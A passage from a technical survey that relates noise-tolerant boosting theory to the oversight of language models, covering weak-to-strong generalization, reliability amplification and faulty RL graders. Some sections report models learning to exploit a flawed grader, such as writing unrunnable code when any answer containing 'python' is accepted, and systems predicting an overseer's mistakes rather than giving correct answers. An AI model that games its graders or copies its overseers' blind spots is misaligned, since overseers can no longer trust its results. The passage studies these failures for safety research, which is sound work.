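| Massart | Each example has its own unknown flip probability, at most η | Annotators mislabel 10% of newsletters but almost no obvious scams |
| Agnostic | The labels can come from any process at all | An annotator marks every email from a pharmacy as spam |
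| Malicious | With probability η, an adversary replaces an example and its label | A spammer plants invented emails in the training set |

Random noise is a special case of bounded (Massart) noise, which is a special case of adversarial (agnostic) noise. Harsher noise does not always weaken the guarantee for boosting, because a weak learner for a harsher model must work on messier data, and the booster can rely on this stronger assumption. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that a booster for the agnostic model is therefore not automatically a booster for Massart noise.

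### Massart noise

*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) notes that under Massart noise, the lowest possible error on noisy labels is the average flip probability. This can be far below η, the upper bound on the flip probability, if only a few examples are hard to label.

The booster that Diakonikolas and colleagues designed reaches a noisy error of η(1 + O(σ)), where σ is a small number, after on the order of log²(1/η)/g² calls to a weak learner. The weak learner must have an edge on the noisy labels whenever no example's flip probability exceeds ½ − σ. The clean error is at most the noisy error divided by 1 − η, because whenever the final classifier is wrong about an email, the observed label differs from its prediction with probability at least 1 − η. At η = 10%, this bound is about 11%.

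For purely random flips, the same guarantee is much stronger. A noisy error close to η then means a clean error close to zero, which appears to break Kalai and Servedio's barrier. This is possible because the weak learner here is assumed to do more than theirs. In the earlier example, suppose that the booster keeps all 260 emails labeled spam and a random 35% of the 740 labeled legitimate. The two labels are now equally common, so "always legitimate" has no edge on them. The flip rates are now uneven, at 42% for legitimate emails and 8% for spam. A weak learner that tolerates Massart noise with σ below 0.08 must still find a rule with an edge on this data, while one that tolerates only uniform flips need not.

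As the booster reweights the emails, it has to keep the weighted flip rate on each one below one half. It uses MadaBoost's capped weights, which give a flipped label on an email with a vote of v exp(v) times the weight of a correct one. At 10% noise, flipped and correct labels have equal expected total weight when v reaches ln 9, about 2.2. The booster therefore withholds any email whose vote gets close to that, as described earlier for the pharmacy emails.

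Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no efficient booster of this kind can do noticeably better than η, even if almost none of the labels are wrong. For η = 20% and σ = 0.1, their hard case contains 20.4% spam, and fewer than one email in 10,000 is a legitimate email with a flip rate of 20%. All other labels are correct, so fewer than one label in 50,000 is wrong. To force a useful answer from the weak learner, the booster has to discard about three quarters of the emails labeled legitimate. This raises the flip rate of the few noisy emails to 49%. The weak learner is guaranteed to be useful only if every flip rate is at most 40%, so the weak learner can answer "always legitimate" and leave the booster with an error of about 20%. The booster cannot find and remove the noisy emails because it never receives the same email twice.

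This hard case depends on the weak learner's guarantee failing completely because of a few emails. A weak learner whose accuracy declined gradually as the noise grew would still be useful on such data, so we can infer little about typical weak learners from the lower bound.

### Agnostic boosting

When the labels can come from any process, no algorithm can guarantee a small error. Agnostic learning instead aims for a noisy error close to opt, the noisy error of the best rule in some reference class, such as all small decision trees.

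Ben-David, Long and Mansour (2001) first tried boosting in this setting in *Agnostic Boosting*. Their weak learner returns a rule whose error exceeds opt by at most a fixed amount, and their booster's final error is well above opt. Dmitry Gavinsky's *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning* improved the result. If the fixed amount is 25 percentage points and opt is 5%, Gavinsky's booster guarantees an error of at most about 20%.

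Kalai, Mansour and Verbin (2008), in *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning*, got close to opt by changing the requirement on the weak learner, which must return a rule with an edge of g whenever some rule in the reference class has an edge of at least β. With a small change to the branching-program booster, they reached an error of opt + β plus an arbitrarily small amount, and β can often be as small as the user likes. For example, suppose each email has a single numerical score and each rule in the reference class marks an email as spam if its score falls in any of five intervals. The weak learner can return the one interval that makes the fewest mistakes, because if the best set of five has an edge of 0.1, some single interval has an edge of at least 0.01.

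In *Potential-Based Agnostic Boosting*, Kalai and Kanade (2009) found a simpler algorithm that changes labels instead of weights. For each example, it computes MadaBoost's weight w, a number between 0 and 1, then keeps the label with probability w and otherwise replaces it with a coin flip. The coin flips cancel out on average, so a rule's average agreement with the new labels equals its weighted agreement with the old ones. The emails don't change, so the weak learner has to work only on the emails that the filter receives, not on every possible weighting of them.

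Kalai and Kanade give two reasons why this result does not contradict Long and Servedio's theorem, even though MadaBoost's potential is convex. Their booster can also add the negation of its current classifier, which an ordinary convex potential booster cannot do, and an agnostic weak learner has a stronger guarantee than a weak learner for random noise.

The four points illustrate the second difference. At 10% noise and with γ just below 0.037, MadaBoost stops because neither coordinate has an edge, and its final vote misclassifies the penalizers. But the rule that tests whether x₁ is positive would still agree with about 73% of the labels after Kalai and Kanade's relabeling. If that rule is in the reference class, an agnostic weak learner has to return a classifier with an edge, so a learner that can return only the two coordinates is not an agnostic weak learner. Kalai and Kanade describe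 their analysis as a theoretical justification for MadaBoost's noise tolerance, and their booster performed about as well as MadaBoost in preliminary experiments. The justification holds only when the base classifiers are rich enough to meet the agnostic weak-learning condition.

More recent work has reduced the number of examples that agnostic boosting needs. It mostly uses a weak learner whose edge is at least a fraction r of the best rule's edge, up to a small shortfall. If the best rule agrees with 75% of the labels and r is 0.2, the weak learner's rule must agree with about 55%. The table gives the number of labeled examples needed to come within ε of opt, leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the base classifiers, so only the ratios are meaningful. Udaya Ghai and Karan Singh published the two algorithms listed after Kalai and Kanade's, in 2024 and 2025. The last two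 come from *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2025) and *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2026).

| Algorithm | Labeled examples | With r = 0.2 and ε = 0.1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Kanade, 2009 | 1/(rε)⁴ | 6.25 million | Polynomial |
| Ghai and Singh, 2024 | 1/(rε)³ | 125,000 | Polynomial |
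| Ghai and Singh, 2025 | 1/(rε)², plus 1/(rε)³ unlabeled | 2,500 | Polynomial |
| da Cunha and colleagues, 2025 | 1/(rε)² | 2,500 | Exponential in the number of examples |
| da Cunha and colleagues, 2026 | 1/(rε)² | 2,500 | Polynomial in the number of examples, if r and the weak learner are fixed |

In the worst case, every agnostic booster needs at least about 1/(rε)² examples. The 2025 algorithm reaches this limit by brute force, much like the unlimited-time booster that Kalai and Servedio describe. It runs a version of AdaBoost on every possible labeling of the training set. One of these labelings matches the best rule in the class, so it has no noise and AdaBoost works on it. The algorithm then filters the resulting classifiers and tests the rest on held-out data.

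The 2026 algorithm avoids the exponential search, but its polynomial bound on the number of calls to the weak learner is still very large. If the weak learner needs m₀ examples per call, the bound is of order n^(m₀ + 3) for n training examples, which is about 10⁴⁴ calls even with m₀ = 10 and n = 2,500. The algorithms by Ghai and Singh are a better choice in practice.

All of these guarantees bound error on the noisy labels. If the true rule is in the reference class and an adversary flips 10% of the labels, then opt is at most 10% and the booster's noisy error is at most about 10%. Its clean error can be as high as 20%, because it can be wrong both where it disagrees with the observed label and where it agrees with a flipped one. More data cannot fix this. If two rules disagree on 20% of emails and the adversary makes the labels follow each rule on half of these, the labels do not reveal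 which rule is true.

### Malicious noise and smooth boosting

In the malicious model, the adversary can replace the emails as well as their labels and knows everything about the learning algorithm. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that, for many classes of rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error of ε if the noise rate η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For a target error of 5%, the limit is 4.8%. To see why, suppose two rules disagree on a share ε of emails. These emails arrive with correct labels at the rate (1 − η)ε. If the adversary sends the same emails with the opposite labels at the rate η, the two labels are equally common when η = ε/(1 + ε), and the algorithm cannot tell from the data which rule is true.

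*Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) showed how boosting can cope with lower noise rates. Suppose that 1% of the training examples are bad and that the weak learner works as long as bad examples have at most 10% of the weight. If the booster never gives any example more than ten times its starting weight, the bad examples can never have more than 10% of the total. AdaBoost has no such limit, and in the earlier example of one wrong label among a thousand emails, twelve misses raised that email's weight to 460 times its starting value.

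Servedio's algorithm, SmoothBoost, enforces the limit through its stopping rule:

1. Give every example a weight of 1.
2. Call the weak learner and add the new base classifier to an equal vote.
3. Give a weight of 1 to each example whose average margin so far is below a goal θ, and a smaller weight to the others, depending on how far they are ahead.
4. Stop when the total weight falls below a share κ of its starting value.

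Until the algorithm stops, the total weight of the m examples is at least κm and no example has a weight above 1, so no example has more than 1/(κm) of the total. When it stops, the total weight is below κm and every example that still misses the goal has a weight of 1, so fewer than a fraction κ of the examples miss it. The final vote therefore has a training error below κ. With an edge of 0.1 and κ = 10%, the bound on the number of rounds is about 2,100, compared with 116 for AdaBoost.

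The weights resemble MadaBoost's, but the guarantee comes from tying the weight limit to the target error κ. If a fraction η of the examples is bad and the weak learner can tolerate up to a fraction b of the weight on bad examples, κ must be at least η/b. In Servedio's example, η is 1% and b is 10%, so the training error can fall only to 10%. With 10% random flips, a weak learner that tolerates b = 40% would give a training error of 25%, which is worse than what the branching-program boosters guarantee. Smooth boosting is most useful when bad examples are rare but can be arbitrarily bad.

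For data that a weighted vote classifies with margin γ, Servedio also supplies a weak learner that tolerates bad examples. In its simplest form, the learner gives each base classifier h a vote proportional to the weighted average of y·h(x), as the unhinged loss does. Each clean example pulls this average toward the correct vote by at least γ, while a bad example can pull it back by as much as 1. The learner therefore tolerates bad examples if their share of the weight is below roughly γ. Because each example's weight is also limited, the method tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order εγ, the same order as Long and Servedio's later ceiling for convex methods. For a target error of 5% and γ = 0.07, the proof covers a noise rate of only εγ/32, or about one bad example in 9,000.

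Servedio proved that no booster can spread its weights much more evenly and still guarantee a training error below κ. Such a booster, combined with this weak learner, would tolerate more malicious noise than Kearns and Li's limit allows.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) extends the smooth boosting result to "nasty" noise, in which the adversary sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to replace. It shows that a weak learner that tolerates malicious noise is enough to build an accurate classifier under nasty noise too.

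## An error-prone overseer as the source of the labels

Language models get much of their training signal from human overseers. Developers reinforce the answers that overseers rate highly and penalize those they rate poorly, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Overseers make mistakes, and they will probably make more when systems produce work that people cannot fully understand, such as a million lines of complicated code. One hope is to combine many unreliable judgments into a reliable one, as boosting does with base classifiers.

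### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, named this problem reliability amplification in 2016. The task is to combine several copies of a system that usually behaves well into a system that behaves badly much less often.

The problem comes from a training method called iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The method repeats four steps:

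1. A human overseer breaks a hard question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current AI system answer the subquestions.
3. The human combines the subanswers into an answer.
4. The AI system learns to predict the answer that this team gave.

At first the system answers at random and the human does all the work. Once the system can answer easy questions, the human can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the system then learns. The human and several copies of the system together only have to do a little better than one copy. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, they still provide a useful training signal. Boosting likewise accumulates small advantages over many rounds.

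Errors also accumulate. If each copy has a 1% chance of giving a bad answer, and one bad answer spoils the result, a team of ten copies fails 9.6% of the time. Replacing each copy with its own team of ten raises the failure rate to 63%.

Christiano's remedy is a vote among three copies. They discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and each approves or rejects the three proposals. The procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If each copy fails 1% of the time, two or more are bad only 0.03% of the time, and exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time. If the two good copies can always tell good answers from bad ones, the failure rate falls to about 0.03%. If they cannot do so at all, a single bad proposal wins a third of the time and the failure rate stays at 1%.

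Any advantage the overseer has over chance helps, because the procedure can be repeated. This advantage resembles the edge in boosting, but a small one requires many copies of the system. If the bad proposal is chosen a quarter of the time instead of the third expected by chance, it takes 17 rounds to reduce the failure rate from 1% to 0.01%. Each round uses three copies of the previous system, so the final system needs about 129 million copies of the original.

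The copies must also fail independently and be able to agree. Suppose each copy picks at random from 99 acceptable answers and one bad one. If the copies cannot recognize acceptable answers other than their own, no vote brings the failure rate below 1%. Independence is doubtful for AI overseers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that AI agents share weights, training processes and data, so their work is more correlated than that of human researchers.

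### An unreliable learner and unreliable labels

In boosting theory, the weak learner is unreliable but the labels are true. In *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023), for example, an unknown function called the concept assigns every example its true label, while the weak learner may fail completely on any given call with probability below some fixed number less than 1.

The booster uses the true labels in every round, both to reweight the examples and to check whether a new rule has an edge. If the rule has none, the booster can call the weak learner again.

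An overseer could serve as a weak learner if the true labels came from another source. For example, several reviewers might predict whether a program will crash, and running the program would then give the true label. A reviewer who is wrong 40% of the time could still contribute to an accurate vote. But when the reviewers' judgments are themselves the labels, the booster has no true labels to check them against, and the 40% error rate becomes the noise rate η.

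Even with true labels, a single overseer with fixed opinions is not a weak learner, because its weighted error is 1 when all the weight is on the questions it gets wrong. Several overseers can meet the requirement together. Suppose three overseers are each wrong about 10% of the questions, but never about the same ones. An equal vote is then right on every question with a normalized margin of at least ⅓, so for every weighting one of the three has an edge of at least ⅙. But if all three are wrong about the same question, no weighted vote gets it right, and none of them has an edge when all the weight is on that question.

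*EnsemW2S* (2025) is closer to boosting. It trains weak models iteratively on human-level labeled data, then combines them into a stronger supervisor for a more capable model. The human-level labels stand in for the true labels, so the method depends on their being correct.

Christiano and colleagues do not assume access to true labels in iterated amplification. The goal of training is implicit in how the human breaks up questions and combines the answers. Their experiments cannot show what happens when the human makes mistakes, because they replaced the human with a hand-written algorithm. The system learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of calls to the algorithm, while the system trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

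Accuracy fell slightly at each step. The system was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate on a hard question than the system was on questions one level easier, because the team needed several correct subanswers.

### Why training concentrates on the overseer's mistakes

The concern about overseers can be stated as an argument with three premises, for a system that learns to answer yes-or-no questions:

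1. The overseer's judgments serve as the labels.
2. Some of the judgments are wrong.
3. Training concentrates on the questions where the system and the overseer disagree.

The conclusion is that as the system improves, training concentrates more and more on the overseer's mistakes.

The first premise describes a common way of training, but there are others. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model never has to solve the task or judge it as a whole. In this setup, a mistaken criticism affects training only if the strong model acts on it.

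The third premise holds for AdaBoost and many other methods. Under LogitBoost's potential, which is also a standard loss for training neural networks, an example's influence is one minus the probability that the system assigns to its label. If the system is 98% confident in its answers, a label that disagrees with its answer has 49 times the influence of one that agrees. Reinforcement learning can work similarly if it compares each reward with the average. When the overseer approves 90% of the system's answers, the reward for an approved answer is 0.1 above the average and the reward for a rejected one is 0.9 below it. The premise does not hold for the unhinged loss, which gives every example the same weight throughout training.

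With yes-or-no answers, the system and the overseer disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose the overseer is wrong 10% of the time and the two make errors independently. The expected numbers of disagreements in 1,000 questions are then as follows:

| System's error rate | System wrong, overseer right | Overseer wrong, system right | Share due to the overseer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
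| 30% | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 3% | 27 | 97 | 78% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

For any overseer error rate below 50%, the share passes one half when the system becomes more accurate than the overseer, so a better overseer only postpones the problem.

An overseer's mistakes do not necessarily make the system worse. If the overseer is wrong about one in ten similar questions, the system can give the correct answer with 90% confidence, as an unrestricted LogitBoost does. The mistakes do harm if the system is too limited to adjust its confidence this way, as on Long and Servedio's four points, or if it is flexible enough to learn which questions the overseer gets wrong and copy the mistakes.

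### Asking the overseer again

Taking the majority of several judgments reduces per-query errors, which vary from one asking to the next, such as a slip by a tired reviewer. If each judgment is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three judgments is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.86%. With five judgments, the overseer's mistakes cause most of the disagreements between the system and the overseer only once the system's own error rate is below 0.86%.

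Taking the majority of repeated judgments does not correct persistent errors, which the overseer makes every time the same question comes up. Suppose an overseer always answers 2% of questions incorrectly and errs independently 8% of the time on the rest. A single judgment is wrong almost 10% of the time. The majority of five judgments is wrong 2.4% of the time, and adding more judgments cannot bring this below 2%.

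Voting can make the overseer less accurate. If an overseer answers a certain question wrongly 60% of the time, the majority vote of five independent answers is wrong 68% of the time.

Some persistent errors are more harmful than others. They may be scattered among the questions without any pattern, or they may affect a whole kind of question. For example, an overseer who reviews code changes might misjudge scattered changes that have nothing in common, or might misjudge a whole kind of change.

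| Kind of error | Example | Does asking again help? | Do similar questions help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-query | The reviewer skips a line by accident | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent, scattered | The reviewer always misreads one oddly named variable | No | Yes |
| Persistent, patterned | The reviewer approves every change with a kind of flaw that the reviewer has never heard of | No | No |

Random classification noise covers the first two rows if every question's label is equally likely to be flipped. The theory doesn't depend on whether the reviewer would make the same mistake if asked again, because the booster receives each label only once. The noise model doesn't cover the third row, where even a booster that tolerates random noise learns the reviewer's blind spot.

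Christiano's vote relies on a copy's chance of failing being the same for every question, so it deals only with the first row. He treated inputs that reliably cause bad behavior as a separate problem, called security amplification, where the goal is to make such inputs harder to find. He proposed splitting each input among many copies so that none sees the whole input, in the hope that no copy would receive a misleading phrase or argument intact. He later added that this method cannot work on its own.

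### Errors that cluster on hard questions

The calculations so far assume that the overseer is equally likely to err on every question. Real overseers make most of their mistakes on hard questions. Burns and colleagues write that their weak supervisors' errors depend on the example and are therefore much harder to address than uniform label noise.

Suppose that 80% of code changes are routine and the reviewer misjudges 2% of them, while the other 20% are complex and the reviewer misjudges 42%. The overall error rate is again 10%. Even if every error is per-query, the majority of five judgments is wrong 7.1% of the time, because it is still wrong on 35% of the complex changes. When the 10% error rate was the same for every change, the majority of five was wrong less than 1% of the time.

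This is Massart noise with a bound of 42%, so the booster of Diakonikolas and colleagues would guarantee only that the error is at most about 42%. If the reviewer were wrong about more than half of some group of complex changes, more data would only make the system more confident in the wrong answers for that group.

Clustering also hides some of the system's mistakes, because the system is likely to err on the same questions as the reviewer. Suppose the system's error rate is 1% overall, 0.25% on routine changes and 4% on complex ones. In 1,000 changes it makes ten mistakes. If the errors were independent, the reviewer would share one of them on average. With clustering, the reviewer shares three or four, and comparing the two sets of answers doesn't reveal these mistakes because the answers agree.

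Adding more overseers does not solve this if they share the mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze a student that learns numerical predictions from several weak supervisors. They prove that comparing the supervisors' answers reveals only how their errors differ, not an error they all share. In one example, two supervisors give the same answers in two possible worlds that differ only in the true values, so even unlimited unlabeled data cannot show which world is real. A student trained on supervisor 1 does worse than supervisor 1 in the first world and better in the second. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other.

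### Does the theorem apply to neural networks?

Long and Servedio's theorem is about weighted votes over a fixed set of base classifiers. A large neural network learns its own features, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Some of the citations that Mansour and colleagues collected limit the theorem to "a linear function class", but others omit this restriction.

The theorem does apply to one common way of using neural networks, in which a developer freezes a trained network and trains only a new final layer, called a linear probe, on its features. The features are then a fixed set of base classifiers, and the usual loss for the final layer is LogitBoost's potential. The layer normally has a constant term, but it still fails on the four points when their labels are mixed. If half of the copies of each point (x₁, x₂) become (−x₁, −x₂) with the label −1, changing the sign of the constant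 does not change the loss. Since the potential is convex, the loss then has a minimum where the constant is zero, and the layer misclassifies the penalizers as before.

This shows that a linear probe can fail in the way the theorem describes, but not that it usually does. A large network may have thousands of features, which give the final layer more ways to separate different kinds of questions than two coordinates do.

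For a network whose layers are all trained, the greater danger is that it copies the overseer's mistakes. Li and Cai calculate how much a student copies when it uses squared error and combines a fixed set of features linearly. In the simplest case, the student reproduces the part of the overseer's error that its features can express and loses the rest. In two examples where the overseer's average squared error is 5, the student's error is 6 when its features can express most of the overseer's error and 3 when they cannot. This result covers only students that learn linearly, so a full neural network might behave differently.

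A capable system could avoid copying the overseer's mistakes if it already had the right answers. Burns and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained model may already represent, for example, whether a piece of code does what the user asked, so the overseer only has to elicit this knowledge. But they also expect future systems to have good internal models of human behavior, which would make the overseer's labels, including the mistakes, easy to predict. Training a system to agree with those labels favors predicting the overseer over giving the right answers, because the predictions fit the labels better wherever the overseer is predictably wrong.

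### What the remedies would require of an overseer

Methods that help boosters with noisy labels could be adapted for overseers, but each needs something from the overseer that may be hard to get.

Capping the weights requires only that the overseer's mistakes be uncommon. In the earlier example, where the system had a 1% error rate and the overseer 10%, a disagreement had 49 times the influence of an agreement, and wrong labels had about 78% of the total influence. If the developer limits the ratio to five, the wrong labels' share falls to 35%, and with equal weights it is 10%. The cap reduces the influence of useful corrections by the same factor, so the system learns more slowly from the few labels that could still improve it. A cap also doesn't fix patterned mistakes. If the overseer usually gets one kind of question wrong, wrong labels have most of the weight on those questions even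 when every example counts equally.

Giving up on some examples, as BrownBoost does, requires either a good estimate of how often the overseer is wrong or an automatic adjustment like that of Cheamanunkul and colleagues. Neither separates wrong labels from hard questions, and confusing the two does more harm when the labels come from an overseer. In nine of the 108 disagreements in the table's last row, the overseer is correcting a real mistake by the system. If one of these corrections concerns a rare but dangerous flaw that the system always misses, it looks like the other 99 disagreements, and a method that ignores labels the system persistently rejects would ignore it too.

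Checking a trusted subset requires, for at least some questions, a better source of judgments than the overseer, such as a panel of experts, a slow investigation or a measured outcome. Mistakes are concentrated among the questions where the overseer and the system disagree, so checking those questions finds more of them. When the errors are independent, checking the 108 disagreements finds nine of the system's ten mistakes and 99 of the overseer's 100, while checking 108 questions at random would find about one of the system's mistakes and 11 of the overseer's.

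Checking disagreements cannot find mistakes that the system and the overseer share, so some checks should be random. If the two share a blind spot that covers 1% of questions, a random check of 300 questions has a 95% chance of including at least one question from it. The checks also have to include hard questions. If experts can reliably settle only the easy ones, we learn little from their answers about the questions on which the overseer does badly.

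Choosing how much to trust each of several overseers can require only a modest number of checks. Li and Cai proved that the number depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, which is at most one fewer than the number of overseers. With five overseers, there are at most four such differences, even if the student has thousands of features. This result assumes that every student uses the same linear learning method.

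Kalai and Servedio's okay learner, whose rules correlate with the truth even when one class is rare, would give the strongest guarantee, because the error of a booster that uses it need not level off near the overseer's error rate. But an okay learner still needs labels whose errors are uniform. If the errors are less regular, the overseer would have to be right more often than wrong in every group of questions that training can single out. The reviewer who misjudges 42% of complex changes might meet this requirement, but the reviewer who approves every change with an unfamiliar flaw does not. To check this, the developer needs true labels for some questions in each group, which are hardest to get for the groups that matter most.

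## Experiments with unreliable supervisors of language models

If training concentrates on an overseer's mistakes, a capable system may learn to copy them. Burns and colleagues tested this by using a small language model to oversee a much larger one.

### Learning from a weaker model

They first trained the small model on correct labels, so that it did a task fairly well but still made mistakes. The small model then labeled new examples, and they trained the larger model, called the student, on those labels. For comparison, they separately trained the larger model on correct labels. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap between the small model and this comparison model that the student recovers. For example, if the small model is 60% accurate, the comparison model 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

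The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

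The last task is the closest to real oversight, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, a student that was always right would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor exactly 70% of the time. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the two must sometimes have been wrong together. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before its first pass through the training data was complete. Stopping at the peak would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also concludes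 that the stronger model should not train for too long.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but future systems may be much better at predicting their overseers. To imitate that situation, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to the text of each question. The student then recovered only 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

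### Letting the student keep its own answer

To reduce the copying, they added a term to the loss that rewards the student for agreeing with itself:

loss = (1 − α) × loss against the supervisor's label + α × loss against the student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to yes or no. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

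If the supervisor's label is a firm "no" but the student leans toward "yes", then with α = 0.75 the sum of the two terms is lowest when the student is 75% confident in "yes". The table shows how strongly the label pulls the student toward "no", on a scale where LogitBoost gives a badly misclassified example a weight close to 1.

| Student's confidence in "yes" | Ordinary loss | With the added term |
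|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.23 |

When the student is 60% confident, the pull is negative, so training moves it further toward its own answer. At 98% confidence, a disagreement has about 12 times the influence of an agreement, instead of 49 times. If the system is wrong on 1% of questions and the overseer on 10%, this lowers the wrong labels' share of the total influence from 78% to about 53%.

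The term resembles BrownBoost's strategy of giving up on examples, because both follow the labels early in training and later discount those the model keeps contradicting. But BrownBoost's weights shrink toward zero as the model gets further from fitting an example, while here the pull of a rejected label keeps rising, to a limit of 0.25. The user doesn't have to guess how many labels are wrong, but does need to know roughly how common each answer is. The method also depends on the student starting with a lot of knowledge, whereas BrownBoost starts with none and so has no earlier predictions to weigh against the labels in the first rounds. Neither method can detect when the model is confident but the supervisor is right.

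On the language benchmarks, the added term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student and the smallest supervisor. Training with the term did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. When the question contained the supervisor's answer, the student recovered only about 5% of the gap even with the term.

Simpler ways of handling noise helped little. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. A loss designed to resist label noise did no better than the standard loss.

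### Later methods for discounting suspect labels

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned the same problem to nine AI agents, which proposed and tested methods on their own. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion in predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers recovered 23% of the gap after a week of tuning earlier methods, while the agents recovered 97% in five days.

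Several of the agents' methods work by deciding which labels to distrust:

- One sharply discounts a label when it conflicts with a signal taken from the student's internal activity (93% recovered).
- One estimates, for each example, how likely the supervisor is to be wrong, and corrects the label accordingly (78%).
- One keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal picture of the data, including the labels of similar examples (75%).

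The third method uses a clue that BrownBoost ignores, which is whether similar examples have the same label.

These results probably overstate how much such methods would help a real overseer. The agents could submit predictions any number of times to a service that scored them against the true labels, which nobody has for questions beyond human judgment. When Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to math and coding tasks, one worked on both and the other only on math. They also tried the second method in the list on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

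### Random and systematic errors

Several experiments have found that random label flips are easier to learn from than a real supervisor's mistakes. In one, Burns and colleagues froze a language model and trained only a new final layer, the student, on its features. When the supervisor used a subset of the same features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers and barely improved on them. When they instead used correct labels randomly flipped to the same accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also tried adding random flips to the supervisor's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

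*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found the same pattern in arithmetic. Models did worse when trained on their own earlier answers than when trained on similarly accurate data with random errors. Models still performed well when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the correct answers.

But systematic errors are not always worse than random ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, to labels with random errors at the same rate. It uses the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

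| Images | Error rate | Result with BiomedCLIP's labels, compared with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 27.2% | 0.090 to 0.111 lower |
| Chest X-rays | 28.3% | 0.027 to 0.044 higher |

The X-ray task has 15 classes. One possible explanation is that the model's wrong labels were often near misses that still carried some information, whereas random labels carry none.

In reinforcement learning, a model usually attempts each question several times, a grader marks each attempt right or wrong, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average. If the grader randomly accepts a share a of the wrong answers and rejects a share b of the right ones, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b. When both rates equal η, the multiplier is 1 − 2η, the same factor by which random label flips shrink a base classifier's measured advantage.

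Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such graders in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, flipping the grades on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy on a math test only from 75.85% to 72.02%, although only a fifth of the signal remains according to the formula. But another model collapsed at 30%, so random errors are not always harmless. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

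Systematic errors can be far more damaging in this setting because the model produces the answers being graded and can learn to produce more of those that the grader wrongly accepts. With a fixed set of labels, as in boosting, the noise rate does not change.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built errors into a grader for arithmetic problems. Random errors and the rejection of one common answer format mostly slowed learning. But when the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, versus 85.6% under a perfect grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write code it could not run and then guess the result. "Certainly" did less harm because a model can open with it and still do the arithmetic correctly.

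The random and systematic errors in this experiment occurred at different rates, so it doesn't cleanly compare them. Another of its tests does show that the initial error rate can be a poor predictor of the results. One grader accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one, and another accepted them on only one side. The second made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to err consistently in one direction.

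Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the answer key instead of the grades, training a model on math problems whose reference answers were all wrong. When a language model wrote the wrong answers, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with a correct key. When the wrong answers were random numbers, the model ended up worse than before training. This reverses the usual order, in which random errors do less harm than plausible ones, but a key that is always wrong is not random classification noise, which requires an error rate below one half. A wrong key also withholds the reward from every correct answer. A model can at least sometimes match another model's plausible mistakes, and training on those mistakes had about the same effect as rewarding any answer in the right format.

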